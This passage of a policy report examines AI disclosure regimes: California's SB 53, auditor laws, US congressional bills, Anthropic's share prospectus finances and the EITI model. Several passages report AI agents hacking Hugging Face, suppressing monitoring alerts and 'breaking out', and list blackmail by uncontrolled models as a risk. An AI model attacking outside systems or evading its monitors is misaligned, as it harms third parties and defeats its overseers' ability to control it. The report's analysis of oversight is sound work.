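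If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is below the threshold or breaking the law. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered. Requiring developers to publish their compute total would be the obvious solution. The requirement would need careful drafting, because under the present redaction clause a developer could try to withhold the total as a trade secret.

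Employees could expose a false figure, but the law's special whistleblower protections cover only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who schedules work on the chips, or an accountant who pays for them, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### What the first year showed

At first, the Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system for the law and offered only interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026, the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, thought it was too soon to judge whether the law was working, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

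SB 53 was tested in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Stealing a frontier model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

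The hack caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it belonged to the fourth kind, and whether it did is arguable. CalMatters describes the law's threshold for reporting as high. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition that would cover attacks like this one, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The public knew about the hack because OpenAI announced it. Other breakouts became public weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

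The fullest outside assessment of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Singer also helped write the 2025 report behind the law. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that governments may entrench bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies check the claims. The report calls this a "critical first step" but recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation of models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI systems that could take over AI research.

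The statute relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or test a model. The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The attorney general can sue a company over a misleading statement, which is a real check, but it is slow and requires some reason to suspect the company. There is little official evidence of how well the state has used its powers. The office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymised and aggregated.

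Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* discloses these moves and notes that all three did their work on it beforehand. The moves are no reason to dismiss its findings, which are unflattering to the law, and Chen's may give the office expertise it needs. But few people understand this field well enough to check a developer's claims, and companies and governments are hiring from the same small group.

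### Disclosure as evidence in court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. According to CNA, he accused the company of violating consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his claim that nobody knows the true extent of the company's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory faces, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

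Nearly eleven months after a transparency law took effect, Bonta, the official who enforces it, was complaining that he did not have enough information, though his complaint is an accusation and he has an interest in making the company look secretive.

He also relied on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. The complaint cites the company's announcement that agents inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publication helped one side of a dispute make its case. If the allegations are true, it also helped hold OpenAI to account, and people who now trust the company less have good reason to. But the episode also makes candour riskier for companies. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and its lawyers may now think that promise was too broad. A duty to report would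 make the same facts available even when a company would rather not publish evidence against itself.

### Auditors in California, New York and Illinois

The main thing SB 53 omits is a requirement for independent audits. An earlier draft would have required them from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The state has since begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state give credentials to "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce the developer's liability. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone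 who, in the past year, was materially responsible at the company for the matter under review.

Those rules leave the largest conflict of interest in place, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, has raised this problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

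In November, a panel of four experts convened by Newsom suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies, and that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licence of any that lost their independence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also recommended cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The Legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to enact these recommendations for them to become law.

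New York and Illinois have also passed laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register from November 2026, as WXXI News reports in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Registration partly addresses California's problem with silent companies, because officials will know which developers accept that the law applies to them.

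Illinois's SB 315 adds the annual independent audits that California dropped. If the audits cover whether a developer meets the law's thresholds, an auditor with access to invoices and chip records could confirm the developer's compute total without publishing it. Much will depend on who appoints the auditors, as it does in California.

### The bills in Congress

According to CNA, Congress was still debating AI regulation in mid-November. Its proposals differ a good deal in how they use compute and financial figures.

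Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026 with four other sponsors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to carry out assessments, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, the findings would go to someone with the authority to act on them. In mid-September the bill was still under consideration, and the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections.

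A Senate bill of 24 September takes the opposite approach, with broad publication and a general consumer regulator. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce it. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act and lists what companies would disclose: the data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse and dangerous operation. The list does not include compute, spending or revenue. The bill has been introduced but is not law.

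A House bill from Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs is the exception, though it too is only a proposal. It would have the FTC set transparency requirements that include details of the computing power used to train a model, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. Beyer hopes the bill will help people decide whether to trust a model for a particular use, such as screening loan applications. Information about the training data might well help with that decision, but the compute figure would be little help.

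Some advocates doubt that these measures are enough without rules about conduct. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. SB 53 faces that risk because it yields to federal law wherever the two conflict. President Trump had already issued an order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI.

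### Reporting how AI builds AI

Several proposals since September concern how much computing power a developer devotes to having AI do AI research, a figure that none of the existing laws requires. Models now write code and run experiments inside the companies that make them. If this work speeds up progress sharply, the danger could grow before any new model reaches the public, and a report due at release would arrive too late. SB 53 partly addresses this through the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but developers write those in their own terms, and any numbers in them need not be comparable across companies.

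California's expert panel recommended that developers disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal version, as a framework rather than a bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that it would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

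Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the government and the public to see more of this activity. They are unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would do little harm if the danger never arises. They propose that the government specify in advance how much automation is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. The government would therefore have a definite use for the disclosed figure, which it lacks for training compute under most of the bills.

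The figure would also be difficult to calculate. A developer would have to decide whether to count an engineer's coding assistant as automated research, or only agents that design and run experiments without supervision. That choice could change the total many times over. A rival that saw the published figure jump might also conclude that it had to automate faster.

### Spending as the trigger

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that compute thresholds are the wrong starting point. It proposes applying the law to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute, and regulating each company's conduct as a whole.

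Their case begins with o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed earlier models largely because reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length before answering, and it improved further when given more computing power per question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on training compute therefore misses small, capable models and the computing used after training. It also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, because ordinary models eventually cross it and take up regulators' time.

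They add that the operation count will get harder to define. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a second model with far fewer operations, lawmakers would have to decide whether the first model's requirements also apply to the second. States could decide differently, leaving a model covered in one and exempt in another, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold. A spending trigger avoids much of this because it doesn't depend on which model caused which expense. It would also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

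Ball later worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and then joined OpenAI. A spending trigger would cover OpenAI, so the proposal does not obviously favour the company, although large companies can usually bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

One objection is that spending is also an imprecise measure of danger. A company could spend billions on self-driving cars without building a frontier model, while a small laboratory could build a dangerous one cheaply by learning from others' work. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state might then need another law. Developers could also manipulate their accounts by classing research as product development or having a partner pay for the chips. One advantage of using spending is that auditors already check company accounts, whereas nobody routinely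 checks a count of operations.

California's revenue test is less suitable than either, because a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet could train the world's most powerful model and still be exempt from the safety framework, the quarterly summaries and the fines.

The choice of trigger can change which companies the law covers. At the prices in the earlier worked example, the model of 1.06 × 10^26 operations costs about $147 million in computing. A company that trains only that model is covered under California's compute threshold, but would be exempt under a spending threshold of, say, $1 billion a year. Another company that trains sixteen models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would spend about $2 billion and not be covered by SB 53. Casper and colleagues' proposal for separate compute and cost thresholds would cover both companies if passing either were enough, though regulators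 would then have two sets of figures to check.

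## Anthropic's share prospectus: finances disclosed under securities law

California uses a developer's revenue to decide which duties apply to it but leaves the figure private. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its revenue on 26 October 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a company to publish its finances first.

### Why a company must publish before it sells shares

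A private company can raise money from banks, investment funds and wealthy individuals without publishing any accounts. American securities law assumes that these investors can protect themselves, because they can ask to see the accounts and refuse to invest if the company won't show them. Someone buying ten shares through a phone app can't get the accounts by asking, so the Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that offers shares to the general public to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Most American companies use Form S-1 for this. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks.

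An independent accounting firm audits the annual accounts in the prospectus, testing the company's records against evidence such as contracts and bank statements. SEC staff read the filing and can ask for corrections or more information, though they don't redo the audit or judge whether the shares are worth buying. The banks that sell the shares also investigate, because investors can sue them, along with the company and its directors, over a material misstatement. Neither the EU's compute rules nor California's law gives so many people a financial reason to look for errors.

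Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which let the SEC comment before the public saw it. A company must then publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November and set its share price on 18 November, a little over three weeks after the S-1 became public.

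Anthropic's annual accounts were audited, but its results for the first nine months of 2026 were not, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in those nine months, so the auditors had not yet examined the period in which the company earned most of its revenue. Investors can still sue over false figures in the unaudited results.

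### Revenue, computing costs and the operating result

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, report how much revenue and compute costs grew from quarter to quarter. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts spending on infrastructure and computing at nearly $9 billion for the first half of the year. If both describe the same costs, the quarterly figures are roughly as follows.

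| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.5 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute costs (estimated) | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute costs per dollar of revenue (estimated) | about 70 cents | just under 50 cents | just under 60 cents |
| Operating result | loss of $1.7 billion | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |

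Anthropic typically orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in a given quarter are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% while compute costs rose 64%, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and returned to a loss.

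A second cause of that loss was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the filing and cites a Bloomberg report of an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for the same quarter. An investor could read that Anthropic lost 3 cents or made 11 cents on each dollar of revenue, depending on which costs the writer counted.

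Press coverage could also mislead readers about computing costs. Israel National News reports only "approximately $5 billion" of additional spending for the third quarter, which seems to cover short-term capacity alone. A reader who compared that with $9 billion for the previous six months might conclude that costs had levelled off, when they had risen by 77% in three months.

### Why the net loss was so large

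Anthropic's filing reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. The company's operating loss for the same period was only about $0.7 billion. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 in return for a note that will convert into ten shares. While a share is worth $10, the company owes the investor $100 worth of shares. If the price rises to $50, the company owes $500 worth, and accounting rules require it to record a $400 loss. The company has not paid out any money, and it records the loss only because investors now think it is worth more.

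Changes of this kind, on notes and similar contracts, made up $72 billion of Anthropic's first-half loss. By the end of September the net loss had reached $104.0 billion. These changes accounted for $94.3 billion of it, and most of the rest also came from outside the company's operations. The charge reflects a real cost to existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks when the notes convert, but a new buyer can allow for that by counting the extra shares from the start, as Mowshowitz recommends.

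The cash figures are easier to interpret. By 30 June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used less than $10 billion since its founding in 2021. The headline loss alone would have given almost the opposite impression. The accounts contained the information needed to correct that impression, but most people would have needed an analyst or a journalist to explain them.

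### Adding up the compute commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. Before the filing, outsiders had to add up these commitments from announcements. InterCapital's investment research report *Meet the Father of Claude* counted at least $145 billion, with more than $100 billion going to Amazon and up to $45 billion to SpaceX. It also listed a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom but gave no price for it.

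The S-1 gave the amounts of commitments to both companies. The figures below come from the Wall Street Journal's account of the draft prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from Strauss and O'Reilly.

| Supplier | Commitment | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion | Five-year leases of computing equipment |
| Google | $111 billion | Cloud computing, payable "regardless of actual usage" |
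| Amazon | $110 billion | The same |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips until 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Cloud computing, payable "regardless of actual usage" |

These five lines total $499 billion but omit some smaller cloud deals. The Journal put the total for all the cloud agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and said that Anthropic couldn't cancel most of them. Adding the Broadcom leases would bring that to about $611 billion. Mowshowitz's total is roughly $800 billion, about $350 billion more than the Journal's figure. That difference is more than ten times what Anthropic earned in nine months.

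The totals can differ this much without any mistakes in arithmetic. An analyst has to decide whether to treat an equipment lease like a cloud contract, whether to count a deal worth "up to" $86 billion at its maximum, and whether to include contracts that Anthropic could cancel or deals it signed after the accounts closed. The analyst can't settle these questions from the balance sheet, because a promise to buy cloud services in 2030 is not yet a debt. Companies describe such promises in the notes to their accounts instead.

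The contracts might have helped, but Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic had not included its agreements to buy computing power in its S-1 filing, although SEC rules require companies to disclose contracts on which they substantially depend. Mowshowitz also found that many of the financial figures he wanted were blank in his copy. Some blanks are normal in a preliminary prospectus because the company has not yet set the share price.

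Even the lower totals matter to a buyer. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and the Broadcom leases would add about $32 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. To pay for what it has ordered, the company has to keep growing, spend its cash or borrow more.

The leases will also change what Anthropic's reported profits mean. Anthropic records the expense of cloud services as the capacity becomes available, but it treats leased equipment more like an investment and spreads the cost over time. Two developers with identical chips and customers could therefore report different operating results because one rents through a cloud company and the other leases directly.

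### The case for counting tokens

Strauss and O'Reilly wrote their article the day after the amendment, urging the SEC to request more information before the listing. Their first complaint is that the filing shows how much Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft in future, but not how much it pays each now or how much revenue it earns through each. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these companies' cloud marketplaces, where they offer Claude to their own customers. They also sell Anthropic computing power and help to finance it.

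This makes it hard to recognise a circular deal. In the simplest kind, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer reports a successful fundraising, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Suppliers have long financed their customers, and the arrangement can work well if the demand is real. If it isn't, the chip maker loses both its sales and the value of its investment. An investor needs to see the payments in both directions to judge how much of a company's business depends on such deals. Strauss and O'Reilly think existing SEC rules could largely provide this information.

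Resolving their second complaint would require new rules. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. The S-1 does not report how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers, its revenue and costs per token, or how much of the capacity under contract has been delivered or is in use.

Revenue alone doesn't show how many tokens Anthropic sold or at what price. Its third-quarter revenue growth of 47% could have come from selling 47% more tokens at the same price, which would suggest that customers still value the product as highly as before. It could also have come from selling three times as many tokens at about half the price, which would suggest that competition is driving prices down and would have used up computing capacity far faster. Because costs are fixed, it matters just as much how much of that capacity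 is in use. A company with idle capacity can take on new customers at little extra cost, while one that is already full has to buy more at short notice, as Anthropic did over the summer.

The proposal is modeled on disclosure rules for oil and gas. Under SEC rules, producers report their output, their average selling price and their average cost of producing a barrel of oil or the same amount of energy in gas. Every producer uses the same definitions, so investors can compare companies. Strauss and O'Reilly want a common definition of the token so that investors could compare AI developers in the same way.

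Tokens are much less uniform than barrels. Different developers' models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model costs far more to produce than one from a small model. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so revenue per token would also depend on how heavily subscribers use the service. Developers use similar chips to serve customers and to train new models, so a company that classed more of its computing as research would appear to produce cheaper tokens.

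None of this seems fatal. The barrel is also a rough unit, because producers usually convert gas into "barrels" by its energy content, although gas tends to sell for much less than oil with the same energy. The SEC could ask for separate figures for large and small models and set one rule for dividing the cost of computing between customers and research. But if investors came to reward high token counts, developers would have a reason to make their models wordier, even under a common definition.

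The objection that disclosure would help competitors is harder to answer. An oil producer sells at a price the world market sets, so publishing its costs gives rivals little to exploit. AI developers set their own prices, and a competitor that knew Anthropic's cost per token would know how far it could cut prices before Anthropic would lose money by matching them. Anthropic would also have to publish its figures while OpenAI, still a private company, did not. Publishing only annual figures in broad categories would reduce the damage. Developers could probably disclose the computing capacity they use first, since it reveals less about how efficient their models are.

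### How investors and the SEC responded

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). They later fell to about 18% above the offer price, according to Israel National News. Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The 1933 Act was chiefly meant to protect such investors.

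Professional investors had clearly used the accounts. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that the research firm Morningstar estimated a share was worth $92, but that its analyst Malik Ahmed Khan warned of "the enormous cost of developing and running its models" and of uncertainty about competition. Lenders were more cautious than shareholders. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one step below investment grade. Both judgements are reasonable for a company with fast growth and very large obligations, since shareholders gain if the growth continues and lenders only get their money back.

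In addition to the public sale, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Several of these companies sell it chips or computing capacity, so some of the money may return to them as payment. The announcement made the investment public, but outsiders can't work out how much of it will return to the investors without knowing what Anthropic pays each supplier.

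The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, had already told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose. *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), an analysis by the Boston law firm Gesmer Updegrove, explains that the agency can act if a company misleads investors about material facts, but doesn't intend to interfere with innovation and has no role in deciding whether a company spends too much on data centres. In the SEC's first AI cases, in 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false or misleading claims about using AI. The law firm expects later cases to concern financing, commitments and the sustainability of revenue at companies that actually build AI, but it does not accuse any particular company of misconduct.

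OpenAI has not listed its shares, though The National reports that it is widely expected to do so in 2027. Until then, outsiders will know much less about its finances than about Anthropic's. Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other developers, which is one reason they wanted the SEC to require more disclosure before the filing went through.

### The AUDIT AI Act

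On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, four senators introduced the AUDIT AI Act (Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence), which would require more disclosure. Its sponsors are the Democrats Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and the Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds. Warner's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, describes it as a bill "to Increase Transparency and Oversight of AI Investments". He argued that investors and policymakers should be able to see where the money goes, "how these deals are being financed" and what the risks are, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026).

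The first part, on financing, would require public companies outside the financial sector to name any joint ventures, special purpose vehicles and variable interest entities that they use for AI, along with other large debt arrangements. They would have to do this in their annual and quarterly reports and in documents offering securities. A special purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity that a company sets up for one project. A variable interest entity is one in which a company carries risk or holds power through contracts, regardless of its share of the votes.

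Suppose a technology company wants a $20 billion data centre. The company and an investment fund create a new entity, which borrows the money, builds the centre and rents it to the company for five years. The company also promises to compensate the lenders if it leaves and the building has lost value. The $20 billion is the entity's debt and, depending on how the partners share control, may stay out of the company's accounts. If demand for AI falls, the company may have to pay on its guarantee just as its revenue is shrinking. Under the bill, the company would have to name the entity and the arrangement. The SEC would decide the remaining details, which IANS says could include ownership stakes, debt levels, major counterparties and contractual commitments.

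This part could also expose circular deals, because a list of counterparties would show when a company's investor is also its supplier. IANS cites a Politico report that Warner was concerned about such arrangements. In *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026), Warner describes the web of AI funding as a potential systemic risk that could spread beyond the companies involved.

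The second part would require companies to state whether they have a policy on governing AI and whether their board has a committee devoted exclusively to it. A company without these would have to explain why, and one with a policy would have to publish it. This is probably the weakest provision, since a company can satisfy it with a bland document and a committee that rarely meets.

The third part would add a standard section on AI risks to the annual reports of companies with significant exposure. According to Faisal, it would cover:

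- dependence on other companies' foundation models
- concentration among compute providers
- volatile costs of training models and running them
- liabilities from data licensing
- reliance on foreign frontier models

A standard list makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject and easier to compare companies. It would include some of the topics that Strauss and O'Reilly want disclosed, but a company could describe its costs as volatile without giving a cost per token.

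The SEC would also have to study how companies account for AI research, revenue and capital spending, and report every year on how automated trading affects the way markets set prices. The accounting study may matter most for comparing developers, because it could lead to common definitions. The agency would have 180 days to write the rules.

The bill applies to public companies, so it would not cover OpenAI directly before a share offering. It would cover OpenAI's listed investors and suppliers, whose reports might reveal part of its financing. AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) describes another bill, proposed in June by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, under which the federal Office of Financial Research would collect data from banks, insurers and funds on their exposure to AI infrastructure and report to Congress. By combining these data,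 the office could find that many lenders depend on the same few borrowers, which would be hard to discover from separate company reports.

The AUDIT AI Act's prospects are uncertain. The draft had no bill number when Faisal described it, and Warner wanted to pass AI safety legislation first. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help a bill with two Democratic sponsors, though Republican support would still be useful in the Senate.

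### Trust among investors and among everyone else

Anthropic's filing gave investors good reasons to trust some claims and doubt others. It showed that the company had real revenue and plenty of cash, but that its profits were fragile. Investors could respond by buying, selling or declining to lend, and could sue if the figures proved false.

The prospectus was less useful to people other than investors. Disclosure under securities law centres on material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. A data centre's effect on a town's electricity bills may matter greatly to the town but be too small to affect Anthropic's profits. California's maximum fine for breaking its safety law is $1 million per violation, about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue for nine months. The fine alone would be unlikely to make a breach material,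 although damage to the company's reputation might.

The prospectus discusses the dangers of AI because they could hurt the business. The Wall Street Journal found a "sprawling list of risk factors" that ran from cyberattacks to possible blackmail by uncontrolled models. Such lists also protect a company in court, because investors would struggle to claim they were misled about a danger that the prospectus described. This gives companies a reason to list almost everything, and a long list gives readers little idea of which dangers are likely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the most serious dangers and mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly.

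The share price doesn't measure public trust either. According to The National, about 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless the day before the listing because of AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself. That same week, investors offered the company tens of billions of dollars. Both groups could have been right, since a business can be profitable and dangerous. The accounts were relevant mainly to whether Anthropic was a good investment.

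The filing did give critics useful information. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also reads Anthropic as willing to host outside evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. The two positions are compatible, because a company could hold back an unsafe model without slowing its research in general. But anyone deciding how far to rely on the promise now has the company's own account of how slowing down could hurt it.

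The prospectus also identifies who could keep or break that promise. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake chooses four of the seven directors. New shareholders will have little say. They can sell their shares if they think Anthropic is taking too many risks, but they can also sell if they think it is being too careful.

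## The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative: disclosure run by governments, companies and civil society

Investors who dislike what they read in Anthropic's accounts can sell their shares, or sue if the figures prove false. Citizens whose government sells the country's oil can do neither, and often they have had no accounts to read. An oil company might pay a state royalties, income tax and a bonus for signing the contract, each to a different agency, under terms both sides kept secret. Citizens who saw little benefit from the oil couldn't tell whether the company had paid too little, officials had stolen the money or the government had spent it badly.

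Many countries rich in oil and minerals remain poor and corrupt, which scholars call the "resource curse". The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl studied six oil exporters and found that extraction coincided with economic development only in Norway (cited in Sovacool and Andrews, 2015, *Does transparency matter?*). In 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, proposed the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) to make the money from extraction traceable. The idea grew out of Publish What You Pay, a campaign by civic groups around the world.

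EITI is now a non-profit association with a secretariat in Oslo, and 55 countries follow its standard. Its *2025 Progress Report* counts $3.3 trillion of government revenue disclosed through it so far. Governments join voluntarily, but once they join, they must require companies operating on their territory to report.

### How a country joins and reports

A government first announces publicly that it will follow the standard and appoints a senior official to lead the work. It then sets up a multi-stakeholder group, a standing body of government, companies and civil society that decides what the country will report and oversees the reports. According to Sovacool and Andrews, Liberia's group included the ministers of finance and of mines, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, a timber association, the national bar association and a council of chiefs. The group agrees on a work plan with costs and deadlines,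 and the government applies to EITI's international board, which decides whether to accept the country as a candidate. *The Transparency Paradox* (David-Barrett and Okamura, 2013) describes these steps as they stood that year.

The group then decides which companies and payments are large enough to include. Each company reports what it paid, and each government agency reports what it received. An independent administrator reconciles the figures by comparing them and asking both sides to explain any difference. The group publishes the result and tries to get people to discuss it, for instance at town meetings.

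Finally, in a step called validation, EITI's secretariat reviews the evidence, consults the people involved and advises the board, which decides how well the country meets the standard. Fenton Villar's *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* cites research showing that countries took 17 months on average to get from a public commitment to candidate status, and another four years to reach full compliance.

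The three parties have different reasons to take part. A company that has paid its taxes would like the public to know, because people may otherwise blame it when the money disappears. A finance minister may want to find out what other ministries have been collecting. Civic groups can join the meetings where officials and companies decide what to publish, which they had never been able to do in some of these countries.

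### A small reconciliation

The figures below are hypothetical. Three mining companies and the state each report one year's payments, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Company reports paying | State reports receiving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| B | 86 | 71 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 44 | −4 |
| Total | 246 | 235 | 11 |

The total gap of $11 million understates the problem, because C's difference cancels out part of B's. Adding the differences without regard to their sign gives $19 million.

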